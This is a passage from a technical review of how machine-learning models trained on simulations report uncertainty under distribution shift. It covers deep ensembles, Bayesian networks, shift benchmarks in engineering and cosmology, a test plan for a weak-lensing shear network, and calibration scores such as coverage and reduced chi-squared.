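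*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why this can work. The task is to predict how patients would fare with and without a treatment. The shift is covariate shift, so only the data are lacking. In the paper's diagram, curves drawn from a Bayesian network agree where there are untreated patients to learn from and spread apart where there are none. The researchers had their models withhold a recommendation when the disagreement was high. On two standard benchmarks, this gave better results than withholding it for patients whose estimated chance of treatment was close to 0 or 1.

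Broad evidence also favors ensembles. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the "de facto gold standard" because they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detection of out-of-distribution inputs in several independent benchmarks. It adds that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

The networks need not disagree far from the data, though. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. The user has to check whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble of straight lines fitted to the same data by least squares is an extreme case. There is only one best line, so all members reach it from any starting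 point. Their disagreement at $x = 5$ is zero, although the correct standard deviation with 100 simulations is 0.51.

### Failures described between 2018 and 2021

By 2021, researchers had described several ways in which a network can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. One occurs in classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear score for each class in each region. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters an unbounded region and stays in it. From then on, the gap between the leading class's score and the others generally grows in proportion to distance.

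The network converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so its confidence grows as the gap between the scores grows. With two classes and a gap that grows from zero by 1 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 99.3% at a distance of 5 and 99.995% at 10. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction. Rescaling the probabilities or rejecting low-confidence cases cannot catch such inputs. The paper also proves that a network built from RBF units gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

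The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but many physical measurements have no such range. The same reasoning applies to regression. If a ReLU network outputs the logarithm of its variance, that logarithm continues in a straight line outside the simulated range, so the stated variance goes toward zero or infinity depending on the slope.

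*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) explains that a typical classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, not from the training data. It proposes using a Gaussian process as the output layer and making the earlier layers preserve distances between inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains why changing the output layer alone is not enough. The Gaussian process works on features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. Without constraints, those layers can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, and the Gaussian process is then confident about both.

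Simulation-trained networks seem particularly exposed to this. If a detector artifact never occurs in the simulations, training does not encourage the network to represent it, and the network may compute the same features for a real observation with the artifact as for one without it.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Bayesian neural network that closely approximates the posterior can be less accurate than an ordinarily trained network on shifted data. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On unaltered photographs, the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate.

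Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero. The weights attached to these pixels never affect a prediction on the training data, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up a corner pixel at test time, the Bayesian network multiplies the pixel's value by random weights. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which drives these weights to zero, so the pixel has no effect on the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same happens for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data.

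This behavior would be useful in a model that is linear in its weights. If the second input is always zero in the simulations and its weight has a standard normal prior, a value of 3 in a real observation adds 9 to the variance of the prediction and leaves the mean unchanged. In a neural network, the random contributions pass through nonlinear units, so they also distort the mean.

Izmailov and colleagues note that deep ensembles avoid the damage because their members are trained in the ordinary way. But if every member gives zero weight to an input that was constant in training, the members will not disagree when that input changes. This is harmless if the input is a noisy corner pixel, but a drawback if it is a temperature reading that the simulator holds fixed and that affects the real answer. The prior that Izmailov and colleagues propose, which allows little variation in the unconstrained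 directions, improves accuracy under shift but presumably weakens the warning from rising uncertainty in the same way.

The width of a Bayesian network's distributions can be hard to interpret. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) shows that the predictive distribution does not narrow as the network and the training set grow in proportion, and suggests that the remaining uncertainty reflects the prior. In the graph networks studied in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), the posterior over the output weights widened with more data, while predictive uncertainty fell. A wide distribution on real data is therefore informative only when compared with the same model's distributions on held-back simulations.

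### Ensemble members that share an error

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) measure how much ensembles can understate their errors when their members are too similar. Graph neural networks handle data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining each node's values with its neighbors'. Vieira and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting weights kept making nearly the same predictions. They call this "epistemic collapse" and link it to averaging over neighbors, which smooths out differences.

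In one test, ensembles of five neural networks predicted missing traffic speeds on a road network. Their typical error was 13.6, better than the 16.4 of a baseline that always predicts the mean and spread of the training speeds. But they did worse on the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving the true answer a low probability, scoring 2.39 against the baseline's 1.37 (lower is better). The ensembles' uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked at locations with training data. A Gaussian process on the same roads, whose uncertainty grew away from the measured locations, scored 0.98.

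This was the worst of the eight data sets. On most of the others, the ensembles beat the baseline but improved little on a single network. On well-known image benchmarks, an ensemble reportedly assigns about 20% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network does. On the graph data, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression. It was just as small or smaller on two data sets with deliberate covariate shift.

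*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion. In the released version, the ensemble's members share part of their network. Training them independently roughly halved the overconfidence, but the ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2 at 100 steps ahead. Intervals that should have contained the outcome 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time. As the title suggests, an ensemble may correctly rank its predictions from more to less reliable and still give error estimates that are far too small.

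### Bias counted as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete in principle. Their argument about bias concerns networks that output both a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance, as ensemble members often do. Training fits the variance to the squared differences between the answers and the predicted mean. If the true mean is $f(x)$, the expected squared difference is

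$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

The learned variance includes the error of the mean as well as the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but every ensemble member's mean is off by 0.5 in the same direction. Each member learns a noise level of about 0.51. Their predictions agree, so the epistemic term is zero and the whole error counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Anyone who interprets the aleatoric term as irreducible noise would wrongly conclude that a better model could not help.

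Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with an ensemble on a synthetic curve. On the left, the curve oscillates rapidly, completing more than seven cycles between 0 and 0.4, and has almost no noise. On the right, it is simple but very noisy. The ensemble reported low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty on the left, where a correct method would report the reverse. Its members had all failed to learn the oscillations, partly because training favors simpler functions, and had made much the same errors.

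Jiménez and colleagues also argue that deep ensembles miss part of the variance. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects random starts and data order but not the variation between possible data sets. In the ensemble of straight lines, the members do not disagree at all. To measure the missing variance, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets from the synthetic curve and trained 10 networks on each. The spread of these 200 networks was larger than the uncertainty from a 10-network ensemble. The other methods they tried also underestimated this spread, including ensembles whose members train on random resamples of one data set.

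In most fields this comparison is impractical because there is only one data set. Simulator users can generate as many data sets as their computing resources allow, so they could train each ensemble member on its own simulations and include the data variability directly.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and assessing bias separately. In their example, bias makes the predictions differ from the training answers, which raises the aleatoric term and widens the total interval. For a simulation-trained model, even the combined epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be too small. When the simulator is wrong, the training answers contain the same error, so a network can reproduce them perfectly without the simulator's error appearing in either term.

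### A prior that depends on the new input

In a standard Bayesian neural network, the posterior over the weights is fixed after training, and an unfamiliar input does not change it. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) made the distribution of the weights depend on the inputs, so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, object that distance alone can mislead. A model trained on data clustered around the boundary between two classes may do well on distant inputs, while a model trained only on the extremes may fail in the middle, where the boundary lies.

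Their method conditions the prior on both the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the new input $x^*$. For two classes it is

$$p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto \prod_{x \in \{x_1, \dots, x_N, x^*\}} p(y{=}0 \mid x, w)\; p(y{=}1 \mid x, w).$$

Each factor is largest, at 0.25, when the weights $w$ make both classes equally probable, and falls to about 0.01 when they give one class a probability of 99%. The prior therefore gives more probability to weights that make uncertain predictions, including at the new input. The training answers then shift probability toward weights that make confident predictions, but at the new input they do so only as far as they constrain the prediction there.

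Computing a new posterior for every input would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to approximate it. Training this network requires examples of shift, which they create by repeatedly drawing small random samples from the training data. Small samples differ from the full set by chance, and training penalizes uneven performance across them. They prove that with enough samples, at least one sample will probably be close to the unknown test distribution. The main version of this result assumes that the test inputs lie within the range of the training inputs.

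In a synthetic regression, the training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5, the test inputs ran from 0 to 1, and the noise grew with the input. Of the four methods compared, only the proposed method reproduced the growing noise. In a synthetic classification task with no training data in the middle of the range, its uncertainty was correctly higher in that gap than at the edges, and it had the lowest calibration error.

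On real data, the method was the most accurate in six image experiments and had the lowest or close to the lowest error on three regression data sets. These experiments tested how accurate the predictions were, not whether the intervals contained the true values. The training sets also included some shifted cases. In the corrupted-photograph tests, for example, 10% of the training images were corrupted.

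The method addresses covariate shift but does little about missing domain knowledge. If the training data are simulations, every random sample contains the simulator's answers, including its errors. Good performance across all the samples then means that the model agrees with the simulator under many mixtures of inputs. A missing effect could still raise the uncertainty if it produced unusual inputs, but the size of the rise would not reliably indicate the size of the error.

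### Reporting uncertainty about the input separately

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, take a different approach. They argue that predictive uncertainty cannot reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar, and that models should report "domain uncertainty" as a third quantity alongside the aleatoric and epistemic terms. It is based on $p(x \mid D)$, the probability density of the input according to the training data. Together with the prediction it gives the joint distribution

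$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, D).$$

Researchers usually measure the disagreement in an ensemble of classifiers as the entropy of its average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. With $M$ equally weighted members, this cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 for five members, so very different degrees of shift can produce similar values near the limit. The variance used in regression has no such limit. The disagreement between classifiers can also be close to zero on an unfamiliar input if all the members are confidently wrong in the same way.

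Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One in five test images was a photograph of a house number, which fits none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many of the CIFAR-10 images, and epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers. When the most uncertain images were discarded and accuracy was measured on the rest, ranking by epistemic uncertainty worked worst. Ranking by aleatoric uncertainty or by the probability of the top class worked better, and a ranking that included the true input density worked best.

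The true density is not available in practice, and estimating it for images is very hard. Earlier studies found that generative models can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. A single joint score also does not show whether the doubt comes from the input or from the prediction. Reporting the two separately avoids this, and a user could check $p(x \mid D)$ before running the predictor. For simulation-trained models, this means checking whether a real observation resembles the simulated ones.

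Domain uncertainty is well suited to inputs in sparse regions, although it can flag inputs that the model gets right, as in the first of the four worked cases. When domain knowledge is missing, it helps only if the real inputs differ noticeably from the simulated ones. In the fourth case, the real inputs had exactly the same distribution as the simulated ones, so any method that uses only the simulations and the unlabeled real observations would give the same uncertainty as if the simulator were right.

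## Building tests that reproduce the shift

A model's design gives only a rough idea of how its uncertainty will respond to a shift. A more direct approach is to create a shift in data with known answers and measure how the model's errors and stated uncertainty change.

The usual test measures the average loss $\ell$ on a random subset of the simulations held back from training, so it does not reproduce the shift. It estimates $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{train}}}[\ell]$, but a user needs $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{real}}}[\ell]$. Holding back more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the difference between these two averages. A random split is still useful for detecting overfitting and failed training.

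Five kinds of test go further. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Test | Mismatch it imitates | What a pass supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out a range of simulator parameters | Real cases where simulations are missing or sparse | The model extrapolates that far along that parameter | Any error in the simulator |
| Add an instrument effect in increasing strength | A known effect of uncertain size | The model tolerates the effect up to a certain strength | Effects that nobody thought to add |
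| Train without one physical process, then test with it | Missing domain knowledge | Leaving out that process does little harm | Other missing processes |
| Test on an independently built simulator | Many differences in physics and numerical method at once | The predictions do not depend on what differs between the two simulators | Assumptions that both simulators share |
| Test on real cases with known answers | The actual shift | Average performance on cases like those in the sample | Real cases that nobody can label |

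### Holding out a range of parameters

A developer can run this test without new simulations by training on one part of the parameter range and testing on another. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind for neural surrogates, networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. Its four tasks cover hot rolling of metal slabs, sheet metal forming, stresses in an electric motor's rotor, and the flow of heat and air around a heatsink. The data sets range from 512 simulations for the heatsink to 5,000 for hot rolling.

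For each task, engineers named the input parameter with the most influence on the result. Setinek and colleagues split the simulations along that parameter into a source range for training and a target range for testing, with no overlap, at three levels of difficulty. The same difference in a parameter can change the results a lot or very little, so they also measured how easily a classifier could distinguish the simulated results in the two ranges. Their scale runs from 0, when the classifier cannot distinguish them, to 2, when it always can.

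The next table gives the errors of one network, Transolver, at medium difficulty without adaptation to the target range. The errors are normalized and averaged over all predicted quantities.

| Task | Distance between source and target results | Error in source range | Error in target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 1.77 | 0.027 | 0.940 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.93 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Electric motor | 0.31 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
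| Heatsink | 1.77 | 0.225 | 0.560 |

The error grew 35-fold in hot rolling and did not grow at all for the motor. The source error was also a poor guide to which network would have the lowest target error. In hot rolling, an older design called PointNet had a larger source error than Transolver (0.035), but its target error of 0.305 was only a third as large. A developer who compared the two on a random split would have chosen Transolver, despite its larger target error.

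This is pure covariate shift, since the same simulator supplies the correct answers in both ranges. A surrogate that passes may still be wrong about real steel if the simulator is wrong. The benchmark also measures only errors, so it does not show whether the networks' stated uncertainty would have risen in hot rolling.

The test needs to change for models that infer parameters, such as those trained by neural posterior estimation. If the training angles in the ball throw stop at 70 degrees, the exact posterior assigns zero probability to 75 degrees. Even a perfectly trained network would then fail on every held-out throw, which only confirms that the prior excluded them. Holding out a range of a parameter the model does not infer, such as tailwind strength, is more informative because the correct angle remains possible under the prior.

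### Adding instrument effects in graded strength

Often the developer knows that an effect exists but not how large it is. Applying it to the test data at several strengths shows how much of it the model can tolerate. In the worked example, the instrument's offset can take any value, and the coverage of the model's 90% interval follows exactly:

| Offset added to each reading | Average error | Stated standard deviation | Coverage |
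|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 82% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 32% |

If laboratory measurements show that the real offset is at most 0.5, the coverage is at least 88%, provided nothing else differs. Without such a limit, the table is of little use because the reader cannot tell which row applies.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provide a template for graded tests of uncertainty in their study of classifiers, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They rotated and displaced images of handwritten digits by increasing amounts. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to photographs from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. In 37 million online advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. They also tested a text classifier on posts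 about topics it had not been trained on, and gave several models completely unfamiliar data. They call the corruptions covariate shift, although blur, like the scratched lens, changes $p(x \mid y)$.

They compared an ordinary network with several ways of improving its uncertainty:

- Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant, chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-back data.
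- Dropout switches off random units and averages the predictions over many such passes.
- Stochastic variational inference approximates a Bayesian posterior over the weights.
- Last-layer versions apply dropout or variational inference to the final layer only.
- The deep ensembles had ten members each.

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew, whatever the method. Good calibration on unshifted test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well under little or no shift, but its calibration error rose considerably as the corruptions became stronger. On the shifted advertising data, it made the network's probabilities worse. This matters for simulation-trained models because developers can easily recalibrate them the same way, using held-back simulations.

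Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Their advantage did not come from size alone, since doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its results under medium or strong shift. The exception was handwritten digits, where variational inference was the least accurate method on unshifted images but had by far the best probabilities under strong shift. It was hard to get working on larger problems, and it performed so poorly on the advertising data that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of that comparison. A method's success on a small test problem is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another problem.

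Later work has mostly confirmed that ensembles are a strong choice, although they helped little on the graph data of Vieira and colleagues. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs in tables of medical data.

Most of these tests used classifiers, but simulation-trained models often predict continuous quantities. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) proposed measures for continuous predictions and tested them on a weather data set with natural shifts.

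### Leaving out one physical process

Developers can often add instrument effects to finished simulations, but they usually have to switch physical processes on or off inside the simulator. To imitate missing domain knowledge, they train a model on simulations that leave out a process and test the model on simulations that include it. The reverse test imitates a simulator that includes an effect absent from reality.

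The test works only if the network is not retrained between the two steps. White, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Inferring Weak Lensing Shear*, trained networks to measure shear, the slight stretching of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. They started with simple simulated images, then added a blur that varies across the image, then stars, then cosmic rays and faulty detector columns. In the fifth setting they reduced the number of galaxies. They trained ten new networks for each setting and tested them on images from that same setting, so these tests involved no shift.

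The coverage stayed close to its intended value throughout, and the typical error rose only from about 0.0014 to 0.0018. These results show that a network can learn to allow for stars and detector faults when its training images contain them. White and colleagues point out that the experiments do not address distribution shift. A shift test would apply the networks trained without stars to the images with stars. Both already exist, so the test would avoid the roughly 60 hours on one graphics processor needed to train each new network.

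The most dangerous processes to leave out of a simulation are those that change the observation in the same way as the parameter of interest. A blur that is wider in one direction stretches galaxy images much as shear does, so a network trained without such a blur could include its effect in the shear estimate. An isolated cosmic ray looks nothing like shear and is probably a much easier test. If a model passes only easy tests, its developer has learned little about how it would respond to a missing process whose effect resembles that of the parameter.

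### Testing on another simulator

Independently built simulators differ in many ways at once, including some that nobody would have thought to test separately. The CAMELS project gives cosmologists an unusually good collection for testing dataset shift, with thousands of simulations of small regions of the universe produced by several codes. These codes cannot resolve individual stars or the surroundings of black holes, so each uses its own approximate "subgrid" recipes for how exploding stars and black holes heat and expel gas.

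de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, trained graph neural networks to infer $\Omega_{\rm m}$, the fraction of the universe's energy density that is matter. The inputs were the positions of about 1,000 galaxies and their velocities along one direction. Separate networks learned from three suites of simulations, named Astrid, SIMBA and IllustrisTNG, and de Santi and colleagues tested each network on suites it had not seen. The one trained on Astrid transferred best. They then added the mass of each galaxy's stars to its inputs and repeated the tests:

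| Inputs | Average relative error on Astrid | Average relative error on other suites | Squared error relative to stated variance on Astrid | Squared error relative to stated variance on other suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | 11.8% | 4.0–13.1% | 1.6 | 0.2–2.4 |
| Positions, velocities and stellar masses | 9.6% | 10.7–20.7% | 1.8 | 2.8–14.2 |

A ratio of 1 in the last two columns means that the stated uncertainty matches the typical error. Adding stellar masses made the network more accurate on the suite it was trained on, but less accurate and much more overconfident elsewhere. In the worst suite, errors were typically almost four times the stated standard deviation. This version would have looked better in a test on a random split of the Astrid simulations. It might also have looked better in a test on a single other simulator, because some scores improved on a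 suite called Magneticum. De Santi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on simulations that are as diverse as possible.

They give two reasons for Astrid's success as a training set. Its simulations contain from 30 to 5,000 galaxies, a much wider range than in SIMBA or IllustrisTNG, and some galaxy properties also vary more in response to its parameters. The first reason fits a later result in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026), where a network trained on IllustrisTNG failed on the paper's new simulator mainly where there were more galaxies than in any training example. But variety in the parameters is not sufficient, since a network that de Santi and colleagues trained on IllustrisTNG simulations with 28 varying parameters, instead of the usual six, did not transfer well. Retraining the network on Astrid simulations with a narrower range of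 galaxy counts would test their explanation directly.

Two details make the transfer look somewhat better than it was. First, the scores for positions and velocities exclude five predictions, one on Astrid and four on Magneticum, with errors above about 3.7 stated standard deviations. These came from simulations with extreme settings, and they are exactly the cases that matter when checking for overconfidence. Second, De Santi and colleagues chose to focus on the Astrid network after comparing how well the networks transferred, so the other suites were no longer fully independent tests of it.

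In *Learning the Universe*, Lovell, Starkenburg and colleagues (2024) used the distributions of galaxies' brightness and color in four CAMELS suites to infer the matter density $\Omega_{\rm m}$, the strength of matter clustering $\sigma_8$, and four parameters for the effects of stars and black holes. Within each suite, the stated uncertainties matched the errors well for nearly all the parameters, but a model trained on one suite generalized poorly to the others. Lovell and colleagues attribute this to the suites' different subgrid recipes and to insufficient flexibility in how they modeled the galaxies' light.

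The different inputs probably explain much of the contrast. A galaxy's color depends on when its stars formed and how much dust it contains, and the subgrid recipes strongly affect both. Positions and velocities depend more on gravity, which all the codes model in the same way. De Santi and colleagues suggest that their network uses a physical relation between positions and velocities, since networks given only one of them did worse and did not transfer reliably.

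A test between two simulators can score only quantities that mean the same thing in both. $\Omega_{\rm m}$ does, but the CAMELS parameters for the effects of stars and black holes have the same names across suites but different meanings. For example, one of them sets the speed of galactic winds in IllustrisTNG, while in Swift-EAGLE it controls how the energy released by stars depends on their chemical composition.

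### Simulators with shared assumptions

Agreement between simulators can exaggerate how well a model will do on real data, because their developers read the same literature and often make the same approximations. Suppose that learning from simulator A shifts a model's answers by $s + e_A$, where $s$ comes from assumptions that A shares with simulator B and $e_A$ comes from A alone. Simulator B has a corresponding error $s + e_B$. If the errors simply add, a model trained on A and tested on B is off by

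$$(s + e_A) - (s + e_B) = e_A - e_B.$$

When a model trained on simulator A is tested on simulator B, the error $s$ that both simulators share cancels. If $s = 2$ and the simulators' individual errors are $e_A = 0.3$ and $e_B = -0.1$, the test gives an error of $e_A - e_B = 0.4$, but the error on real data is $s + e_A = 2.3$. Adding more simulators that share the assumption behind $s$ does not reveal this error.

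The CAMELS suites do share assumptions of this kind. Nagamine and colleagues note that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid compute the motion of gas differently, but all tie the properties of galactic winds to the scale of the galaxy or its surrounding halo of dark matter. Their developers also tuned them to reproduce similar observations of the nearby universe. The physics may therefore vary less than one would expect from the number of codes. All the simulated catalogs that de Santi and colleagues used also contain exact velocities, whereas astronomers measure real ones with errors, and real surveys may select galaxies differently.

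Shared assumptions are not always a problem. All the codes use the same law of gravity, for example, and few cosmologists would want a test simulator that used a wrong one. Developers also tune the simulators to real observations, which keeps the tuned properties realistic. Shared assumptions are a serious problem when they are doubtful and the answer depends on them. *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report* (Itow, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the difficulties of cosmology, where validation is often limited to simulations that may not fully capture real data.

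Developers can address this by choosing a test simulator with different physics, not just different code. Nagamine and colleagues designed theirs to differ in this way, basing the effects of exploding stars on detailed simulations of the hot gas bubbles they create instead of on the properties of whole galaxies. Developers can also list the assumptions that all the available simulators share and vary the doubtful ones individually. A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass, because if a model fails on another plausible simulator, there is little reason to expect it to work on real observations.

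### Testing on a few real cases

Real cases with known answers include every mismatch between the simulations and reality, even those the developer has not identified. A few such cases can be enough to reveal a large error, especially if the developer checks the average error as well as the coverage. In case 3, the 90% interval has a true coverage of 82%, so it should contain the answer in about 25 of 30 real cases. That result would give a 95% confidence interval for the coverage of 65% to 94%, which does not rule out the intended 90%. The average error in the same 30 cases would be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.13, which is clear evidence of a bias. In case 4, where the real inputs have exactly the simulated distribution, ten labeled cases would typically show an average error of 1, with a standard error of 0.22.

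Confirming good coverage takes more data. If the interval contains the answer in 90 of 100 cases, the true coverage could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. With 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to 88% to 92%.

These calculations assume independent cases that represent the intended use. Frames from the same video are not independent, so a thousand frames from one recording of a robot may contain little more information than a few separate movements. Labeled cases are often the easy ones, such as bright nearby galaxies or robots in a tidy laboratory, so the sample may differ from the data the model will be used on. Developers who use some of the labeled cases to correct the model need others to test it.

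### A test plan for one model

The shear network of White and colleagues is a good example because its simulator can switch effects on and off. One version was trained on 3,000 images with variable blur, stars, cosmic rays, faulty columns and 240 galaxies per square arcminute. Before seeing any test results, its developers might require its 90% intervals to cover the true shear at least 85% of the time in every test. With 1,000 images per test, the standard error of the coverage is about 1 percentage point, small enough to distinguish 85% from 90%. With 100 images, it would be 3 points or more.

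| Order | Test | Images | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random split | 1,000 | Existing images |
| 2 | 80 galaxies per square arcminute instead of 240 | 1,000 | Existing images |
| 3 | Blur 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40% wider than in training | 5,000 | The same 1,000 scenes, simulated again at each width |
| 4a | Stars, for a network trained without them | 1,000 | Existing images and an existing network |
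| 4b | Noise that is correlated between neighboring pixels | 1,000 | New noise in existing scenes |
| 5 | Images from another simulator | 1,000 | Sections of a separate sky simulation |

If the random split fails, the problem lies in the training and should be fixed before the other tests are run. The second test changes the number of galaxies, not the shear. The networks already tend to underestimate large shears, by about 3% in the settings with stars, and White and colleagues suspect this is because the prior makes large shears rare. Testing on even larger shears would mostly measure the effect of that prior.

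The third test uses the same scenes at every blur width, so differences in the results come from the blur and not from the galaxies. The developers should compare the width at which coverage falls below 85% with the telescope's measured blur. Test 4a uses a related network, not the final one, but it gives an idea of what happens when real images contain objects missing from the simulations. The training images have independent noise in each pixel, a known simplification that Test 4b removes.

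For the fifth test, the developers could use the DC2 Simulated Sky Survey, which comes from a different simulator that requires much more computation. Shear varies within its images, so they would compare each prediction with the average shear in that section of the image. The two simulators are not fully independent, because White and colleagues took the brightness and density of their stars from DC2, so a pass would be weak evidence about how the network handles stars. The developers should run this test last and only once. If the network fails and they change it in response, DC2 has become part of the development data, and they need another simulator for the final test.

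The plan's five steps do not include a test on labeled real images, because nobody can independently measure the true shear in a patch of sky. Even if the network passed all the tests, an error shared by both simulators could remain.

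## Scoring the stated uncertainty

A test on shifted data gives a prediction, a stated uncertainty and a true answer for each case, and developers condense these into a few scores. The plan for the shear network used only one score, the coverage of the 90% intervals. But every score leaves some kind of failure undetected, and some scores can improve when a model becomes less useful.

### What good behavior under shift looks like

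If a model's errors grow under shift, its stated uncertainty should grow by the same factor and in the same cases. If the errors stay the same, so should the uncertainty. In case 1 of the worked example, the inputs were unusual but the exact posterior was still right, so a wider distribution would have been a mistake.

The intervals should also be narrow enough to be useful. In the ball throw, a model could return the middle 90% of the prior, from 4.5 to 85.5 degrees, whatever the distance. This interval has correct coverage as long as real throws follow the prior, but the user learns nothing from it beyond the prior. Statisticians call the narrowness of a predictive distribution its sharpness.

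In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of test cases. Case $i$ has true answer $y_i$, prediction $\mu_i$, stated standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$.

### Coverage and width

As formulas, coverage and the average width of the intervals are:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,], \qquad \text{width} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (u_i - l_i).$$

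The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage treats a value just outside its interval the same as one far outside it. Coverage is also an average over cases. According to Haußmann and colleagues, correct coverage at every input is generally unattainable without further assumptions, but developers can compute coverage separately for groups of cases, such as simulated images with few or many galaxies.

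Width does not depend on the true answers at all, so an overconfident model has an excellent width. The interval score combines the two quantities. For an interval that should contain the answer with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

$$(u_i - l_i) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\times\,(\text{distance from } y_i \text{ to the interval}),$$

where the distance is zero if the interval contains $y_i$. For a 95% interval, each unit of distance outside costs as much as 40 units of width. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) uses this score to trade sharpness against calibration in financial forecasts. It evaluates only one interval per case, so it gives no information about the shape of the distribution inside.

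### Errors in units of the stated uncertainty

Dividing each error by its stated standard deviation gives a standardized error, $z_i = (y_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. The mean squared standardized error is

$$\overline{z^2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(y_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

This score should be close to 1. Larger values mean the model is overconfident, and smaller values mean its stated uncertainty is too large. Cosmologists often call the score the reduced chi-squared, as *Cosmological and Astrophysical Parameter Inference from Stacked Galaxy Cluster Profiles Using CAMELS-zoomGZ* (2024) does. It appears in the last two columns of the earlier table on de Santi and colleagues' galaxy networks.

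Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution with twice the stated standard deviation. The mean squared standardized error is then 4. The model's 68% interval extends one stated standard deviation, or half a true one, to each side and covers 38% of the answers. The 95% interval extends 1.96 stated standard deviations, or 0.98 true ones, and covers 67%.

A high value can come from bias or from scatter. The average of the standardized errors, $\bar z$, separates the two:

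$$\overline{z^2} = \operatorname{Var}(z) + \bar z^{\,2}.$$

In case 2 of the worked example, the model's answers were 1 too low and its stated standard deviation was 0.71. The average standardized error is therefore 1.41 and its mean square is 3, of which 2 comes from the bias and 1 from ordinary scatter. Wider intervals could restore coverage, but they would not remove the bias.

Opposite faults can cancel in the score. If typical errors are 1.4 times the stated uncertainty in half the cases and 0.2 times in the other half, the score is exactly 1. The score also uses only the mean and variance of each predictive distribution. The posterior for the 13-meter throw has two peaks, but a single bell curve with the same mean and variance would get the same score, even though it gives a high probability to angles between the peaks.

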